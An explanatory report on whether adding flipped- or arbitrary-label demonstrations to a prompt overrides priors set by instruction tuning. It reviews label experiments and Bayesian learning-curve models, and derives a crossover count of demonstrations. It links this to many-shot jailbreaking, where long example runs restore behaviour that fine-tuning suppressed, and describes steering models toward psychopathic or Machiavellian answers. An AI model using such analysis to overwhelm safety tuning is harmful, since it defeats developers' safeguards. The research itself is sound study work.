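# Whether more examples in the prompt override a prior set by fine-tuning

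## What the question asks and how label experiments test it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from worked examples in its prompt. For instance, someone who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative can paste in a few reviews with their answers, add a new review at the end, and let the model continue the text. Each example, an input paired with its output, is called a demonstration, or shot. The examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in pretraining on a large body of text, so they don't affect a new prompt that leaves them out.

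Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A developer takes a base model, which has only been pretrained, and trains it further on a chosen set of data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that long prompts take computation every time, whereas a fine-tuned model can do its task zero-shot, meaning with no demonstrations. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, together with their answers. For example, the Google Research blog post *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023) pairs a question about the sentiment of "This movie is great" with the answer "Positive".

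All this training leaves a model with inclinations. Given a glowing review and a request for its sentiment, an instruction-tuned model will usually put most of its probability on "positive" before it sees any demonstrations. The probability that a model gives to a task, or to a way of answering, before the first demonstration is its task prior. The prior usually agrees with the demonstrations, so it goes unnoticed. This report is about cases where they conflict because fine-tuning has inclined the model towards one way of answering and the prompt contains examples of another. The question is whether adding more examples eventually overrides the prior and, if so, whether the number needed measures how firmly fine-tuning had fixed it.

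A user with an unusual labelling scheme wants examples in the prompt to override the prior, but a developer who has used fine-tuning to suppress harmful behaviour wants the prior to hold. Long runs of examples can bring suppressed behaviour back. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) study this technique, known as many-shot jailbreaking, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

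A rise in accuracy after adding demonstrations does not prove that the model learned anything from them. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two effects. In task recognition, the demonstrations identify a task the model already knows from pretraining, and it answers from its prior. In task learning, the model learns a new pairing of inputs and answers from the demonstrations. Under the paper's formal criterion, a prediction made by pure task recognition depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels but not on which label goes with which input, so shuffling the labels among the inputs would not change the prediction.

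The distinction grew out of a surprising 2022 finding by Sewon Min and colleagues that giving demonstrations random labels barely lowered accuracy. Pan and colleagues repeated the test on 16 classification datasets and compared it with a version that replaced the labels with numbers or letters. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations, but neither bigger models nor more demonstrations improved much on that. With the replaced labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while the largest GPT-3 model needed only 16 to match its accuracy with ordinary labels.

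*Beyond Prediction* (2026) still cites this split as part of the case for treating demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish similarly between eliciting a capability that a model already has and steering the model against its priors. As Pan and colleagues concede, the two sides of the split can be hard to separate, because a model that appears to learn a new pairing may be matching it to some concept from pretraining.

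But the difference is decisive for whether examples can override a prior. Demonstrations that only identify the task can make the prior harder to override, because the more clearly the prompt looks like sentiment classification, the more confidently the model may apply its usual answers, even when every example contradicts them.

### One sentiment task, three sets of labels

To find out which effect is at work, researchers keep the reviews the same and change the answer words. Suppose the prompt has two demonstrations followed by a new review for the model to label.

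| Review | Natural labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film." | positive | negative | bar |
| "I walked out after an hour." | negative | positive | foo |
| New review: "The cast is superb." | *positive* | *negative* | *bar* |

The last row, in italics, gives the answer that follows the demonstrations. With natural labels, a correct answer does not show whether the model recognised the task or learned the pairing from the examples, since both produce "positive". With flipped labels, the model answers "positive" if it recognises the task and falls back on its prior, and "negative" if it has learned the demonstrated pairing. Flipped labels therefore directly test whether examples can override the prior.

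With arbitrary labels, the meanings of the answer words do little to help or hinder the model. Nothing in "bar" suggests a good review or a bad one, so the model has to learn the connection from the prompt. This makes the condition a useful control. If a fine-tuned model fails with flipped labels but copes with arbitrary ones, it can evidently still learn pairings, and the trouble is that flipped labels contradict the words' usual meanings. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found something close to this split when they compared Google's PaLM models with the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, the paper behind Wei and Zhou's post.

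Arbitrary labels are not perfectly neutral. Pan and colleagues noticed that "0" has a negative association, so they randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, assigned the letters A and B to the classes both ways and found the two assignments about equally easy. Changing the labels also leaves the meaning of the reviews intact. When Lu and colleagues replaced every input word with a random one, even the largest models fell to chance accuracy on almost every dataset. A model given "foo" and "bar" as labels can still use what it knows about praise and complaint, even though neither label names a sentiment.

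The labels also give the model a list of permitted answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave base models eight descriptions of cats and dogs, each labeled with a nonsense word chosen at random from a set of five, so there was no pairing to learn. The models still put 42 to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". An answer of "foo" or "bar" therefore shows that the model has adopted the vocabulary, but it is evidence of learning only if the model picks the right one of the two more often than chance.

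Experiments with flipped labels also need care, because the rest of the prompt can reinforce the prior. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, opened each sentiment prompt with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG and kept it when inverting the labels, so the demonstrations contradicted the instruction as well as the prior. Lu and colleagues used a bare template with the headings "Input" and "Output", which is a cleaner test of the demonstrations against the prior.

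Flipped labels are different from random ones. A random-label test still counts the ordinary answer as correct, whereas a flipped-label test requires the model to infer the new relationship (*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, 2025). In a task with two answers, flipping half the labels at random randomises them, but flipping all of them gives a consistent rule that is the reverse of the familiar one.

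*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) extends the method beyond reviews to a navigation puzzle. The model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" exchanged. It did badly with only demonstrations in the prompt and much better after fine-tuning on the exchanged labels. Since the model could learn the reversed rule, its poor result with demonstrations alone is stronger evidence that the prompt failed to convey the rule.

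### Two ways to score the same answers

Studies score flipped-label tests in two opposite ways, and confusing them reverses the conclusion. Lu and colleagues score their main results against the true label, so calling a superb cast "positive" still counts as correct, and following the flipped examples lowers the score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with natural labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped, which is evidence that the examples overrode the prior. Kossen and colleagues score against the flipped label, so a high score means that the model followed the examples. In a two-answer task with evenly balanced classes, 50% is the line between following the examples and keeping to the true labels under both conventions. Perfect scores are unlikely under either, because a model that judges 80% of reviews correctly and reverses every judgement will match the flipped label only 80%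 of the time.

When a task has two possible answers, the true-label and flipped-label scores normally add up to 100%. Krishna Kumar reports that after eight flipped demonstrations on a standard set of film-review sentences, 47.4% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, matched the true label and 52.6% matched the flipped one. The sum is lower when a model returns some other word, which Lu and colleagues saw mainly in small models, or when the task has a third label. Krishna Kumar also rotated the three labels in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The same model matched the true label 58.9% of the time and the rotated one 27.0%, and the remaining answers, about 14%, matched neither.

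That paper concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, based on its main measure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ, so no model of any size could score above zero. The 52.6% is the informative figure, compared with the model's zero-shot accuracy of 90.4% on the same reviews. Eight contrary examples took the model from nearly always giving the ordinary answer to giving the flipped one about half the time.

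### One number of demonstrations or the whole curve

That experiment stopped at eight demonstrations. Accuracy on the sentiment tasks had dropped by 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight, so the model was still shifting when the test ended, and the effect of further examples is unknown. The flipped-label tests of Lu and colleagues have a related limit, because they varied the share of flipped labels but held the number of demonstrations at 16 per class.

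A learning curve plots the probability or accuracy of the demonstrated answer against the number of demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues measured it at every number from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They needed only a single pass through each prompt, because a language model computes a probability for each piece of text given everything before it. In a prompt with 50 labelled reviews, the probability at the first label is a zero-shot prediction, the probability at the second is a prediction after one demonstration, and so on. They averaged the results over many random draws of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, instead built separate prompts at 25 counts between 0 and 128, which takes more work.

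Measuring probabilities shows changes that don't affect accuracy. If extra examples raise the probability of the flipped answer from 2% to 40%, the model's top choice stays the same, and so does its accuracy. Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy leveled off early while the probabilities kept changing.

For a fair curve, the mix of labels must also stay the same as demonstrations are added. Liu found that when all eight demonstrations carried the same label, accuracy on items from the other class fell to 12% or less, so with an uneven mix, a curve could rise just because one label word had become more common. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models that take images as well as text, using seven demonstration counts from 0 to 32. It balances the labels where possible and changes nothing else in the template.

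Even a carefully measured curve for one model reflects its prior from every source, including pretraining. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, an experimenter has to run the same demonstrations through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the two curves. There are three main views of what that comparison should show. The first is that training shifts a starting probability and demonstrations add evidence until, at some crossover count, the demonstrated answer becomes more likely. Arora and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues supply the mathematics for this view. The second is that some priors limit how far further examples can raise the curve, and the plateaus that Kossen and colleagues report support it. The third is that fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning itself, so that each example has less effect. The analysis by Lee and colleagues supports this view.

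We cannot distinguish these with a single measurement. The invented figures below show the probability of the flipped answer for one base model and for three possible results of fine-tuning it.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 60% | 95% | over 99% |
| Fine-tuned, lower start | 3% | 30% | 85% | over 99% |
| Fine-tuned, ceiling | 10% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
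| Fine-tuned, weaker learning | 10% | 30% | 62% | 96% |

All three fine-tuned models score 30% at 16 demonstrations, so someone testing only at that length would conclude that each had failed to follow the examples. The zero-shot column shows which model started lower. Distinguishing a ceiling from weaker learning requires longer prompts, which are not always possible. Kossen and colleagues had already reached their models' input limits when the curves for flipped labels levelled off.

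## What instruction tuning did to flipped and arbitrary labels

Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models worse at following flipped labels and better at learning arbitrary ones. Lu and colleagues tested both kinds of label on the base models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and on Flan-PaLM, the same three models after instruction tuning on about 1,800 tasks. Newer models have long since replaced the ones Google had in 2023, but the results still need explaining.

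### PaLM before and after tuning

The tests used seven classification tasks. Two measured sentiment, in film reviews and in financial news. The others asked whether a sentence was subjective, what type a question was, whether two questions were duplicates, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a comment was hate speech. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations per class, so a two-answer task had 32, and every test item came with a different set of demonstrations. Lu and colleagues used only 100 test items per dataset to save computation. For the flipped labels, they left out the question-type task because it has six classes, and the task about one sentence following from another because its prompts were too long for PaLM. That leaves five tasks, although a caption in the paper lists six.

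With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the true labels fell as low as 31%, so it gave the flipped answer about 69% of the time. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance. Flan-PaLM followed the flipped labels less often than PaLM on every dataset and at every model size. This consistency matters because with 100 test items, the result on a single dataset has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

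With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the order reversed. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on average and came close to PaLM-62B, a model nearly eight times its size. The larger models gained less from tuning. The gain also varied by task. Flan-PaLM-8B led PaLM-8B by 28 points on film reviews but trailed it by 23 on SUBJ, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) note in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* that SUBJ was not part of Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning. Some of the gain on other tasks may therefore come from familiarity with those tasks rather than a better ability to learn pairings.

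With one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to zero on most datasets, far worse than guessing. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was answering with some word other than "foo" or "bar". The problem disappeared with two or more demonstrations per class.

### How one round of training can do both

The two findings are compatible because only flipped labels set the demonstrations against the ordinary meanings of the label words.

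Suppose, in invented units, that the demonstrations push a base model towards the demonstrated answer with a strength of 3, while the meaning of "positive" pushes it towards the ordinary answer with a strength of 2. The base model then follows the flipped labels. If instruction tuning raises these strengths to 4 and 5, the tuned model does better with "foo" and "bar", where only the demonstrations have an effect, but it gives the ordinary answer when the labels are flipped. Lu and colleagues also conclude that tuning strengthened both influences, and the prior more. They could not tell whether tuning had given the model new associations or made it rely more on those it already had.

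The training data make this combination plausible. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced Google's FLAN method of instruction tuning, describes a version with up to 16 examples in the prompt during both training and testing. Training on such prompts gives a model practice at using examples, which could help with labels of any kind. But the labels in those prompts had their normal meanings, so following the examples and following the prior led to the same answer. Wei and colleagues add that the instruction and the label words together already define the task. A model can therefore ignore the examples and still answer correctly.

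Work on the internals of newer models suggests where the two influences might separate. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared four versions of the same prompt, changing only the two label words: symbols (foo and bar), rare words (zorp and quil), the natural names of the classes (such as animal and food), and those names swapped. The researchers had already located a circuit, a small set of a model's internal parts, that handles arbitrary labels. When they kept only this circuit working in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the margin in favour of the right answer was almost unchanged with symbols and slightly larger with rare words. With natural names, the corresponding circuits in three models preserved only a quarter to a half of the measured effect. The researchers then found 37 more attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another,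 that mattered for meaningful labels but hardly at all for symbols.

If meaningful labels use extra parts of the network, training could change how a model treats "positive" and "negative" while preserving or improving how it handles "foo" and "bar". Flan-PaLM is a different and much older model, so applying this explanation to it is conjecture.

### An instruction-tuned model that followed flipped labels

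Instruction tuning does not always stop a model from following flipped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 belongs to InstructGPT, a family tuned to follow instructions, yet it mostly gave the flipped answers when every label was flipped. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where a perfect reversal would have taken it to 9.7%.

The original GPT-3 models never fell below guessing on the same test, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI's tuning helped. OpenAI had not disclosed whether the two families shared base models or differed in anything besides instruction tuning, so Lu and colleagues decided against comparing them. The PaLM pairs are better evidence about what tuning does. Still, the OpenAI result shows that some instruction-tuned models can follow flipped labels.

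A smaller InstructGPT model behaved more like Flan-PaLM. On film reviews, text-curie-001 labelled 94% of items correctly with arbitrary labels, but scored 74 points lower when it had to follow flipped ones. It could learn a pairing from the prompt, but mostly failed to apply one that contradicted the meaning of the label words. Lu and colleagues assume that text-davinci-002 is the larger of the two, though OpenAI did not publish their sizes. If so, larger models within an instruction-tuned family may be better at following flipped labels, as they were among base models.

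### Symbol tuning

If instruction tuning strengthened the prior because the label words always made sense, training on labels that make no sense might weaken it again. Wei and colleagues tested this with a method they call symbol tuning.

1. Take a model that has already had instruction tuning. They used Flan-PaLM in its three sizes, plus a 62B version with longer pretraining.
2. Collect classification data. They used 22 public datasets, with at most 25,000 examples from each.
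3. Build prompts with no instruction and between 2 and 10 demonstrations per class, in one of ten simple layouts.
4. In each prompt, replace every label with a symbol drawn at random from about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and words. All the positive reviews in one prompt might become "4821", and in the next prompt "lamp".
5. Fine-tune the model to give the right symbol for a new input at the end of the prompt.

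The symbols change from prompt to prompt, so memorising them is useless and the model has to work out the pairing from the demonstrations each time. The procedure took 4,000 training steps for the 8B and 62B models and 1,000 for the 540B model, far fewer than the 21,000 to 60,000 steps used for the original instruction tuning.

Wei and colleagues then tested the models on datasets that neither round of tuning had used. The flipped-label test covered the six tasks with two possible answers, with four demonstrations per class, or eight in total. An answer counted as correct if it matched the flipped label, the opposite of the convention in the PaLM comparison, so a high score here means the model followed the examples. To check that any benefit came from the symbols and not from extra training, they also trained each model for the same number of further steps on ordinary instruction data.

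| Model | Flan-PaLM | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| 62B | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| 540B | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

The first column shows that the demonstrations had little effect before symbol tuning. Flan-PaLM-62B averaged about 80% on the same six tasks with natural labels. With eight flipped examples, it still gave the true label up to 76% of the time, only a few points less. The largest model followed the flipped labels least, so greater size did not help these tuned models follow the examples.

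Extra instruction tuning changed almost nothing, whereas symbol tuning at least roughly doubled the scores, even though its training prompts contained no flipped labels. Wei and colleagues describe this as restoring an ability that instruction tuning had removed, since the symbol-tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM models on average. But they acknowledge that the averages, which are not far above 50%, are not significantly better than guessing. The symbol-tuned 62B model averaged 57.5% with flipped labels. It averaged about 84% on the same tasks with natural labels, so it would have scored about 84% if it had fully followed the flipped ones. It clearly followed them on only three datasets, including SUBJ.

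A score near 50% could also mean that the model had lost the ordinary meanings of the label words. This may partly explain the 8B model's score, since its accuracy with natural labels and no instruction fell from 61.6% to 54.3% across all eleven test tasks. Accuracy rose slightly for the larger models, from 70.0% to 70.8% for the 62B model and from 77.4% to 78.8% for the 540B model, so they could still use the ordinary meanings when the demonstrations agreed with them.

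In a follow-up experiment, Wei and colleagues separated the two influences more sharply by repeating symbol tuning with only one type of symbol at a time. On tasks with arbitrary labels and an instruction, Flan-PaLM-62B rose from 57.0% to 70.8% after tuning on letter combinations and to 71.4% after tuning on words. On flipped labels, it scored 54.2% after tuning on words, but only 33.5% after letter combinations and 30.7% after integers. So a model can become much better at learning pairings and still rely on the usual meanings of words. To weaken that reliance, the training apparently has to use real words as labels in ways that contradict or ignore their meanings. This is good evidence that the PaLM findings reflect two separate changes.

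When Wei and colleagues mixed symbol data with ordinary instruction data, a share of about 16% symbol data was enough for most of the improvement on arbitrary labels, but flipped-label scores kept rising as the share grew. The benefit disappeared when they gave each demonstration its own random symbol, so that there was no pairing to learn.

Symbol tuning also partly undid the effect of instruction tuning on flipped labels with fairly little further training, but this meant changing the weights again, not adding examples to the prompt. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, fine-tuning on a reversed navigation puzzle worked best when the training prompts also contained demonstrations, but there the model was trained on the reversed answers themselves.

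### Chat models and their originals

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran the flipped-label test on open models in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, comparing original Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with versions tuned for chat. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations in total, half as many as PaLM received on a two-answer task. They used 1,000 prompts for each of five tasks and repeated the tests five times with different random draws, so their results are less noisy than the PaLM results.

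In both groups, the small models barely responded to flipped labels and the large ones moved well towards them. Shi and colleagues call the pattern "similar or even stronger" in the original models. The direction of this difference matches the PaLM comparison, but the chat models did not lose the ability to follow flipped labels as Flan-PaLM did. The paper presents these results only in graphs, so the size of the difference is hard to establish. Chat tuning also differs from tuning on 1,800 labelled tasks, where a model repeatedly gives answers such as "positive".

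Their explanation for the effect of size treats flipped labels as noise. In a simplified model that predicts numbers from weighted features, they measure size by how many features the model can use. Suppose that a small model with *r* features already covers everything relevant, and a larger one with *r′* features covers irrelevant ones too. The larger model's extra error is then approximately

(*r′* − *r*) × (*s* + *σ*²) / *M*

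where *s* is the strength of the real signal, *σ*² is the amount of noise in the labels and *M* is the number of demonstrations. The larger model picks up more of the noise, so it is easier to distract.

The theory fits randomly wrong labels better than consistently reversed ones. In its formula, the extra error shrinks as demonstrations are added, because the noise averages out. When the labels are consistently reversed, however, more demonstrations strengthen the evidence for the reversed rule. The theory therefore gives a reason why big and small models differ at 16 demonstrations, but it does not predict how either will behave at 160.

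Shi and colleagues also say that their results fit with other work in which instruction tuning impaired in-context learning. With ordinary labels, instruction tuning can instead raise scores. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how to detect illicit promotion, instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all beat their base versions at 32 demonstrations. The demonstrations agreed with the prior, so either a stronger prior or better in-context learning would have raised the scores, and the result cannot show which of the two had improved.

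### Arbitrary labels before and after fine-tuning

Not every kind of fine-tuning gives a model Flan-PaLM's advantage with arbitrary labels. In a control experiment in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, before and after 5,000 steps of training on a mixture of instruction data. They used 480 short episodes, each with two classes of input arbitrarily labelled A and B.

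For every episode, they compared a prompt with four correctly labelled demonstrations to the same prompt with the labels swapped, and scored both against the original labelling. A model that learns from the demonstrations will score high on the first and low on the second, while a model that ignores them will score the same on both. The gap between the scores therefore measures how much the model learns from the prompt.

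| Llama-2-7B | Matched | Swapped | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.669 | 0.363 | 0.306 | 0.231 to 0.379 |
| After fine-tuning all weights | 0.623 | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.115 to 0.260 |

The fine-tuned model still learned from its examples, but the gap shrank by 0.118, more than a third. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the drop is probably real for this pair of models, since its 95% interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.22 if we treat the two measurements as independent. A second training run might have produced a different drop, and He and Hu did only one run for most of their models.

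Two other models in the same experiment had part of the network frozen during training. The gap was 0.302 with frozen attention layers and 0.275 with frozen feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Both gaps are close to the original model's. The loss seems to have come mainly from training the whole network at once, but this is tentative because it rests on single runs.

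The choice of labels changed the gap more than fine-tuning did. Before fine-tuning, the gap was 0.304 with "foo" and "bar" but 0.537 with X and Y. He and Hu tested the fine-tuned models only with A and B, so it is unclear whether the drop after fine-tuning would be the same with other labels.

A smaller gap might mean that each example now has less effect, an idea that Sorensen and colleagues later test on Spectrum Suite, a much wider collection of tasks. Alternatively, the model may have come to favour "A" strongly during fine-tuning, which would make four demonstrations less effective even if the model learned from them as well as before. Accuracy without demonstrations was 0.492 both before and after fine-tuning, but this does not rule out such a preference. The researchers assigned A and B at random, so a model that strongly favoured "A" would also be right about half the time. To rule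 it out, one would need the probabilities of A and B before the first demonstration.

### What a fixed count leaves undecided

The flipped-label comparisons used 32 demonstrations for PaLM, 8 for symbol tuning and 16 for Llama. None of them tested a tuned model and its original over a range from zero demonstrations to many. Beyond the 32 demonstrations tested, Flan-PaLM could therefore still reach a crossover, at 60 or 200 demonstrations, or level off as Kossen and colleagues saw.

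Lu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations only for arbitrary labels. In the flipped-label test, they varied the share of labels that were flipped. That doesn't show the effect of adding demonstrations, because a prompt with 24 flipped labels and 8 natural ones contains contradictory evidence, and a model may treat it quite differently from a shorter prompt in which every label is flipped. Wei and colleagues also varied the number only for arbitrary labels. Symbol tuning gave a fairly steady advantage across those numbers, except with one demonstration per class, where the advantage was much larger and Flan-PaLM again did worse than guessing.

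Eight flipped demonstrations barely affected Flan-PaLM-62B, but in Krishna Kumar's test, eight led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the flipped answer about half the time. The tasks differed, so these results don't show that either model has a weaker prior, but they do show that eight demonstrations are too few to establish what instruction-tuned models in general can do.

The right number of examples also depends on what they are meant to change. Bigelow and colleagues found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a new persona. A test with a fixed number of examples could therefore find that they override one prior but not another, even if a longer prompt would have overridden both.

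## The view that fine-tuning moves a starting probability which examples can outweigh

On this view, fine-tuning makes some answers less likely at the outset but leaves the model as able to learn from its prompt as before. If 32 flipped demonstrations don't change the model's answers, a longer prompt with more of them could still outweigh the prior.

A shifted starting probability would explain why Flan-PaLM resisted flipped labels but could learn arbitrary ones, where neither pairing starts out more probable. It can't explain why Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on arbitrary labels, but that improvement doesn't contradict the view, because it suggests that tuning also made examples count for more. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. Unwanted behaviour started at a lower probability in the tuned version but still came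 back with enough examples.

### Bayes' rule as a learning curve

Bayes' rule gives the effect that evidence should have on the odds between two hypotheses. For film reviews with flipped labels, one hypothesis is that the prompt follows the ordinary rule, under which praise is "positive". The other is that it follows the reversed rule. The odds on the reversed rule after some demonstrations are

odds before × (probability of the demonstrations under the reversed rule ÷ their probability under the ordinary rule)

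Suppose the odds in favor of the reversed rule start at 1 to 20, and each demonstration is 1.65 times as probable under that rule as under the original. One demonstration raises the odds to 1.65 to 20, two raise them to 2.7 to 20, and six make them roughly even.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, odds of 1 to 20 are about −3, each factor of 1.65 adds 0.5, and even odds are 0. So the log odds after any number of demonstrations are the prior log odds, which we can call *b*, plus the evidence from each demonstration. To get back to a probability, we use

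probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log odds))

Steady learning looks sudden when log-odds are converted to probabilities. In the figures below, the odds start at 1 to 8,000, or a *b* of about −9, and each demonstration adds 0.5 to the log-odds.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −9 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of the reversed rule | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% |

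Every six demonstrations add the same amount of evidence, but the first twelve barely change the model's answers and the next twelve change nearly all of them.

A factor of 1.65 is modest. If a flipped label had a 95% chance under the reversed rule and a 5% chance under the ordinary one, a single demonstration would multiply the odds by 19 and almost cancel a prior of 1 to 20. Real models often learn more slowly than that. Arora and colleagues account for this in their version of the formula with a fitted coefficient for how much the model learns from each example.

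Unlimited evidence of this kind would outweigh any starting probability except exactly zero. A language model gives every possible next word a probability above zero, which seems to favour the view. But the prior that matters here is the probability of a rule, and a model might have no usable representation of that rule.

### When later examples count for less

If the demonstrations are independent, each should add the same amount of evidence on average. Measured learning curves rise more slowly than this. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the *n*th demonstration contributes *A* / *n*^*α*, where *A* is a constant and *α* is the rate at which later examples count for less. Adding up the contributions of *N* demonstrations gives approximately

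*A* / (1 − *α*) × *N*^(1 − *α*)

They write *γ* (gamma) for *A* / (1 − *α*), so the whole curve becomes

log odds after *N* demonstrations = *b* + *γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*)

When *α* is 0, every example counts equally and the evidence is *γ* times *N*. When *α* is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of *N*, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

Bigelow and colleagues add the discount to Bayes' rule because earlier work, including a 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking by Cem Anil and colleagues, found that models' predictions improve along a curve of this shape as the prompt gets longer. They take the derivation from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), where *N* counted training steps instead of examples in a prompt.

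That study trained small networks on mixtures of simple tasks, such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn. The networks tended to start with a simple strategy that worked on any urn and later switch to a more complex one based on the specific urns in their training data. Wurgaft and colleagues treated the preference for simplicity as a prior and the complex strategy's better fit as evidence. Their formula, which has three fitted numbers, tracked the balance between the two strategies in three kinds of task, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. They write that the evidence eventually "floods" the prior. This result supports the mathematics, but the networks learned by changing their weights, so it is only indirect support for the same law within a prompt.

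Whether enough examples can always outweigh the prior depends on *α*. If *α* is below 1, the total evidence grows without limit and eventually outweighs any finite prior. If *α* is above 1, each example's contribution shrinks so fast that the total stays below a fixed limit, and a strong enough prior would hold however long the prompt became. Only measured curves can show which case applies to a language model, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine it.

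### The crossover count

The demonstrated answer overtakes the one the prior favours when the log odds reach zero. Setting the formula to zero gives

*γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*) = −*b*

and solving for *N* gives the crossover count:

*N*\* = (−*b* / *γ*)^(1 / (1 − *α*))

This applies when *b* is negative. If *b* is positive, the demonstrated answer is ahead before the first example. With *γ* at 0.5, the two priors used above give these counts:

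| Prior odds | *b* | −*b* / *γ* | *N*\* if *α* = 0 | *N*\* if *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | about −3 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 to 8,000 | about −9 | 18 | 18 | 324 |

The second prior is three times as strong as the first on the log scale, so overcoming it takes three times as many examples when all examples count equally, and nine times as many when *α* is 0.5. The count is also very sensitive to *α*. Raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the count from 324 to about 1,375.

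A model that would cross over at 324 demonstrations can look as if it never will. After 128 demonstrations, its log odds are still about −3.3, so the demonstrated answer has a probability of only 3%, and its accuracy would probably have changed little.

The crossover count depends as much on the strength of the evidence as on the prior. Halving *γ* has the same effect on the count as doubling *b*, which is one objection to using the count to measure how firmly fine-tuning fixed an inclination. If the demonstrations barely distinguish the two rules, *γ* is close to zero and the count becomes very large. Wurgaft and colleagues make the same point about training, where the switch between two strategies can take almost forever if both make nearly the same predictions.

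### Shifting the prior with a steering vector

Testing the formula requires changing *b* without changing the prompts. Bigelow and colleagues did this with activation steering. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations of one layer.

They built each vector by taking a question with a "Yes" or "No" after it and recording the activations when the answer matched a chosen attitude and when it did not. The vector is the difference between the two averages. Adding the vector, multiplied by a strength *m*, pushes the model towards the attitude if *m* is positive and away from it if negative.

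Their argument for treating this as a change of prior has three steps.

1. Assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. This is the linear representation hypothesis.
2. A weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, then gives the log odds of the concept.
3. Adding *m* times the steering vector to the activations changes that sum by *m* times a fixed amount, *a*, whatever the prompt contains.

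The formula therefore gains one term:

log odds = *b* + *a* × *m* + *γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*)

The new term does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so steering has the same effect as starting from a different prior. In the example with a *b* of −9 and an *α* of 0.5, steering that adds 6 would move the starting point to −3 and the crossover from 324 demonstrations to 36. If we plot the curve against *N*^(1 − *α*), here the square root of the number of demonstrations, steering shifts it 12 units to the left without changing its shape.

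### The fit to yes-or-no questions

The main experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each question presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it. Five sets of 1,000 questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The models rarely endorse these attitudes unprompted. "Yes" expressed the attitude in half of the questions and "No" in the other half, so a model could not score well just by agreeing more often.

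Each demonstration paired a question with the answer that matched the attitude. Bigelow and colleagues averaged the results of 100 random prompts at each of 25 lengths, up to 128 demonstrations. They did this at 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 averages for each combination of model and attitude. They fitted only four numbers, *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α*, to each set of 725.

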